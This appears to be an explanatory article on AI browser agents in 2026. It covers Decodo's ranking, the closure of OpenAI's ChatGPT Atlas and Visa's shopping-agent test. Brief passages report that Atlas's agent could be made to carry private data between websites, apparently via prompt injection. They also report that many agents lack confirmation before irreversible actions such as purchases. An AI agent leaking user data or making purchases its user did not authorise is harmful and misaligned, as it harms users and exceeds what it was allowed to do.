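In August 2026, Decodo, which sells proxy services and web data collection tools, scored 45 agents in ten categories worth two points each. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* that Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act came first with 18 points out of 20, followed by Fellou and ChatGPT Desktop with 17. The ChatGPT Chrome extension got 14, according to TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*.

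Decodo first scored how clearly each developer documented a function in its public material, such as help pages and price lists. It then tested selected claims in real workflows and recorded crashes, freezes, time-outs and lost sessions. The scores are therefore not success rates. An agent could gain points for a well-written help page, and Decodo might miss a crash in one product because it had not selected that function for testing. Neither news report gives the number of crashes.

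Agents scored lowest on transactions, such as purchases, averaging 0.43 points out of two. Six of the 45 agents had full marks, while the other 39 averaged about 0.2. The low average reflects many products with no documented purchasing function as well as agents that failed at the checkout.

The safety results have a similar weakness because they rely on documentation, which changes and doesn't always match what a product does. Of the 35 agents whose developers documented multi-step tasks, 51% had no documented confirmation step before irreversible actions, but some of these may still ask for confirmation. Lagonsin also writes that Claude for Chrome's documented controls require approval for purchases, whereas Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits them.

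Accounts of the study differ on how many agents had documentation of both a completed purchase and a pause for confirmation. Lagonsin reports two, while Juknys (2026), in *Speed is no longer a selling point for AI agents, caution is*, reports three. Juknys was writing for Decodo in a paid section of The Next Web, a technology news site. Decodo benefits from the publicity, and its customers include businesses that automate web browsing. The ranking is useful as a list of what developers promise, but it is weak evidence about which agent works best.

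### The short life of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October 2025 for Mac computers. Most users could download it, but the agent was available only as a preview for paying subscribers. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that versions for Windows, iPhones and Android were "coming soon". Hawkins (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* that none of them had arrived when OpenAI announced Atlas's closure.

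Before Atlas, OpenAI had tried to give its models a browser with Operator, introduced in January 2025, and later with a more general agent inside ChatGPT (Orland, 2025, *We let OpenAI's "Agent Mode" surf the web for us*). An early reviewer, thezvi, considered Atlas an upgrade to that agent but not ready to be anyone's main browser (*Cloud Compute Atlas*). OpenAI encouraged users to make Atlas their default browser by offering those who did higher usage limits for up to seven days.

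By March 2026, OpenAI was planning a "super app" combining ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and Atlas, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026). The plan was still in the news a month before the closure, in Harvey's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* (2026).

On 9 July, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project across a user's apps and files (OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026)). The same day, it merged the Codex desktop app into a new ChatGPT app and announced the end of Atlas. Users had until 9 August to save their data, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Bookmarks, open tabs and history would not move automatically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser,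 which lasted nine and a half months, has closed and no longer receives updates.

Most of Atlas's functions remained available elsewhere. The desktop app has a browser with tabs, downloads, printing and support for password managers. The Chrome extension adds a panel beside the page where ChatGPT can answer questions or start longer tasks. OpenAI also added its cloud browser. Former Atlas users could therefore still have an agent change a hotel booking, but they no longer had a complete OpenAI browser for their other browsing.

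### Other early products

Before agents were common, The Browser Company spent years redesigning Arc, a new browser that did not reach a mass market. Arc barely passed one million App Store downloads, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser*, though that figure excludes desktop downloads from the company's website. The company then developed Dia, a browser centred on AI, and sold itself to the software company Atlassian for $610 million.

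Perplexity kept Comet but changed its price. Glassman reports that Comet began as part of a $200-a-month subscription and became free in October 2025. Since September 2026, users have again had to pay to have it control the browser. Any explanation of why Atlas closed also has to account for why Comet is still available.

### Possible reasons for the closure

OpenAI has not published a conclusive reason for closing Atlas. In the closing announcement, reproduced in MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, OpenAI's James Sun thanked users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser" and said the company was applying what it had learned to the new products. The closure notices give no figures for users, costs or crashes. Explanations for the closure are therefore inferences, though some fit the facts better than others. Because OpenAI kept the agent when it closed the browser,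 a problem the agent still has is a poor explanation.

The mistakes Atlas's agent made are a weak explanation for the closure, because OpenAI moved the agent's capabilities into other products rather than abandoning them. Browser crashes are a more plausible explanation, since an extension leaves Google to keep the browser running. But the known crash fixes came in January and February, months before the closure, and OpenAI still has to keep the browser in its new desktop app stable.

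Slowness doesn't explain the withdrawal either. Atlas beat both of its competitors in the restaurant test, and a model takes just as long to reply in an extension. Slowness may still have kept people from using the agent often, which would have given them less reason to keep a special browser for it.

Cost is harder to judge because browser agents have two kinds of cost. The first is the cost of running the model, which developers pass on to users or limit by capping use. Google allows up to 20 auto browse requests a day on its AI Pro plan and 200 on AI Ultra. The research firm AIMultiple tested ten AI browsers, and the ones that worked as advertised cost $20 to $200 a month. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.17 for one office task with GPT-6.1 Terra, and at that rate 20 tasks a day would cost about $100 a month. OpenAI pays to run the model wherever the agent runs, so closing Atlas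 would not have saved that money.

The second is the cost of developing and maintaining a browser, much of which an extension avoids. A browser needs frequent security updates, and Atlas still needed versions for three more operating systems. Several publications linked the closure to March, when Fidji Simo, then an OpenAI executive, advised staff not to be distracted by "side quests". Engadget argues that Atlas was not a distraction, because OpenAI kept building on it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much maintenance contributed to the closure without seeing the company's budget.

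OpenAI cited security to explain why it wouldn't leave Atlas running after discontinuing it. Its closure notice says that a discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates, which doesn't explain why OpenAI decided to end Atlas. Researchers had shown that Atlas's agent could carry private information from one website to another, but OpenAI's replacement Chrome extension also works in logged-in accounts. The built-in browser's separate logins somewhat limit the damage an attack can do, so prompt injection may have influenced the design of the replacements, though OpenAI has not said so.

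Blocking by websites is a weak explanation for Atlas's closure, because the cloud browser, one of its replacements, is more exposed to blocking than Atlas was. Complaints continued after the closure. The AI Downside's *‘Cloudflare Stopped It’* (2026) quotes a user who tried to cancel a phone subscription with ChatGPT's browser mode until Cloudflare, whose software protects websites from bots, stopped the attempt. This anecdote comes from a site that collects complaints about AI, so it can't show how often blocking happens. Websites can also object in court, as Amazon did when it sued Perplexity, a case listed in a timeline by No Hacks (2026). The lawsuit has not made Perplexity withdraw Comet.

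People's reluctance to change browsers is the explanation that best fits Atlas's closure, because an extension works in the browser they already use. Chrome already holds a user's bookmarks, passwords and logins, and anyone who switches has to set up much of this again. When Atlas launched, Forrester's *Don’t Call It A Browser War* named Chrome's dominance as a hurdle. After the closure, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is shutting down its AI browser* argued that the challenge had been people's habits rather than the technology. Arc's experience supports this, since it had trouble attracting users even though its appeal did not depend on an agent.

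Two facts complicate this explanation. Atlas ran only on Macs, so most computer users could not have switched to it. OpenAI's earlier agent inside ChatGPT required no change of browser, yet The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months* (2026) lists it among OpenAI products that were scrapped or not very successful. If that judgement is right, convenience alone did not create much demand. The agents of 2025 may not have done enough to change people's habits.

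OpenAI's and Perplexity's products had similar faults, but only OpenAI closed its browser. Its larger audience may explain the difference, although this is also an inference. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when Atlas launched, according to Glassman, and Codex had more than five million by July 2026. OpenAI could offer the agent to all of them without a separate browser.

The closure put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Forrester had noted that owning a browser would let the company see what people did outside ChatGPT and handle logins for its agents. The Decoder argues that OpenAI has now lost its way of drawing people away from Chrome, which leaves Google with an advantage in browsing data. OpenAI's extension also depends on a browser that a direct competitor controls.

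### Agents without a separate browser

Although Atlas has been withdrawn, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all still offer agents that use websites. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that personal agents such as Meta's Muse were becoming part of daily life by November 2026. Engadget agrees with a TechCrunch journalist that the browser is "a feature, not the destination". Comet has survived, so it is too early to conclude that separate agentic browsers can't succeed, but OpenAI evidently no longer considers one necessary.

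Moving the agent into a larger app can also make it harder for users to decide what to permit. Atlas users knew they were using a browser, but users of an app that can browse, run code and change files have more to understand. Willison called ChatGPT Work "an extraordinarily confusing and very powerful product", as quoted by The AI Downside.

Wide use is not evidence that the agents work well, either. The payments company Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Roberts reports that they succeeded about 57% of the time. Agents using Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse did best with 82%, followed by a Claude agent with 76%, while an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. Roberts gives 15 attempts per agent, but 15 attempts cannot produce a success rate of 82%, 76% or 64%. Those rates match 37, 34 and 29 successes out of 45, so each agent probably made 15 attempts per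 product.

The customer in the test was another AI agent with a list of needs, such as a television that worked with a child's games console and had a 30-day return period. It volunteered only some of them, and the shopping agent had to ask about the rest. Many shopping agents bought the wrong product or never suggested a suitable one. The test therefore measures how well an agent finds out what someone wants, and a faster browser or a better extension would not improve that. Paying more for a model helped but did not solve the problem. The five most expensive models averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%.

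Visa has an interest in agents that buy things, and it expects people to trust them soon. It is still unclear who is liable when an agent makes a purchase its user did not authorise.
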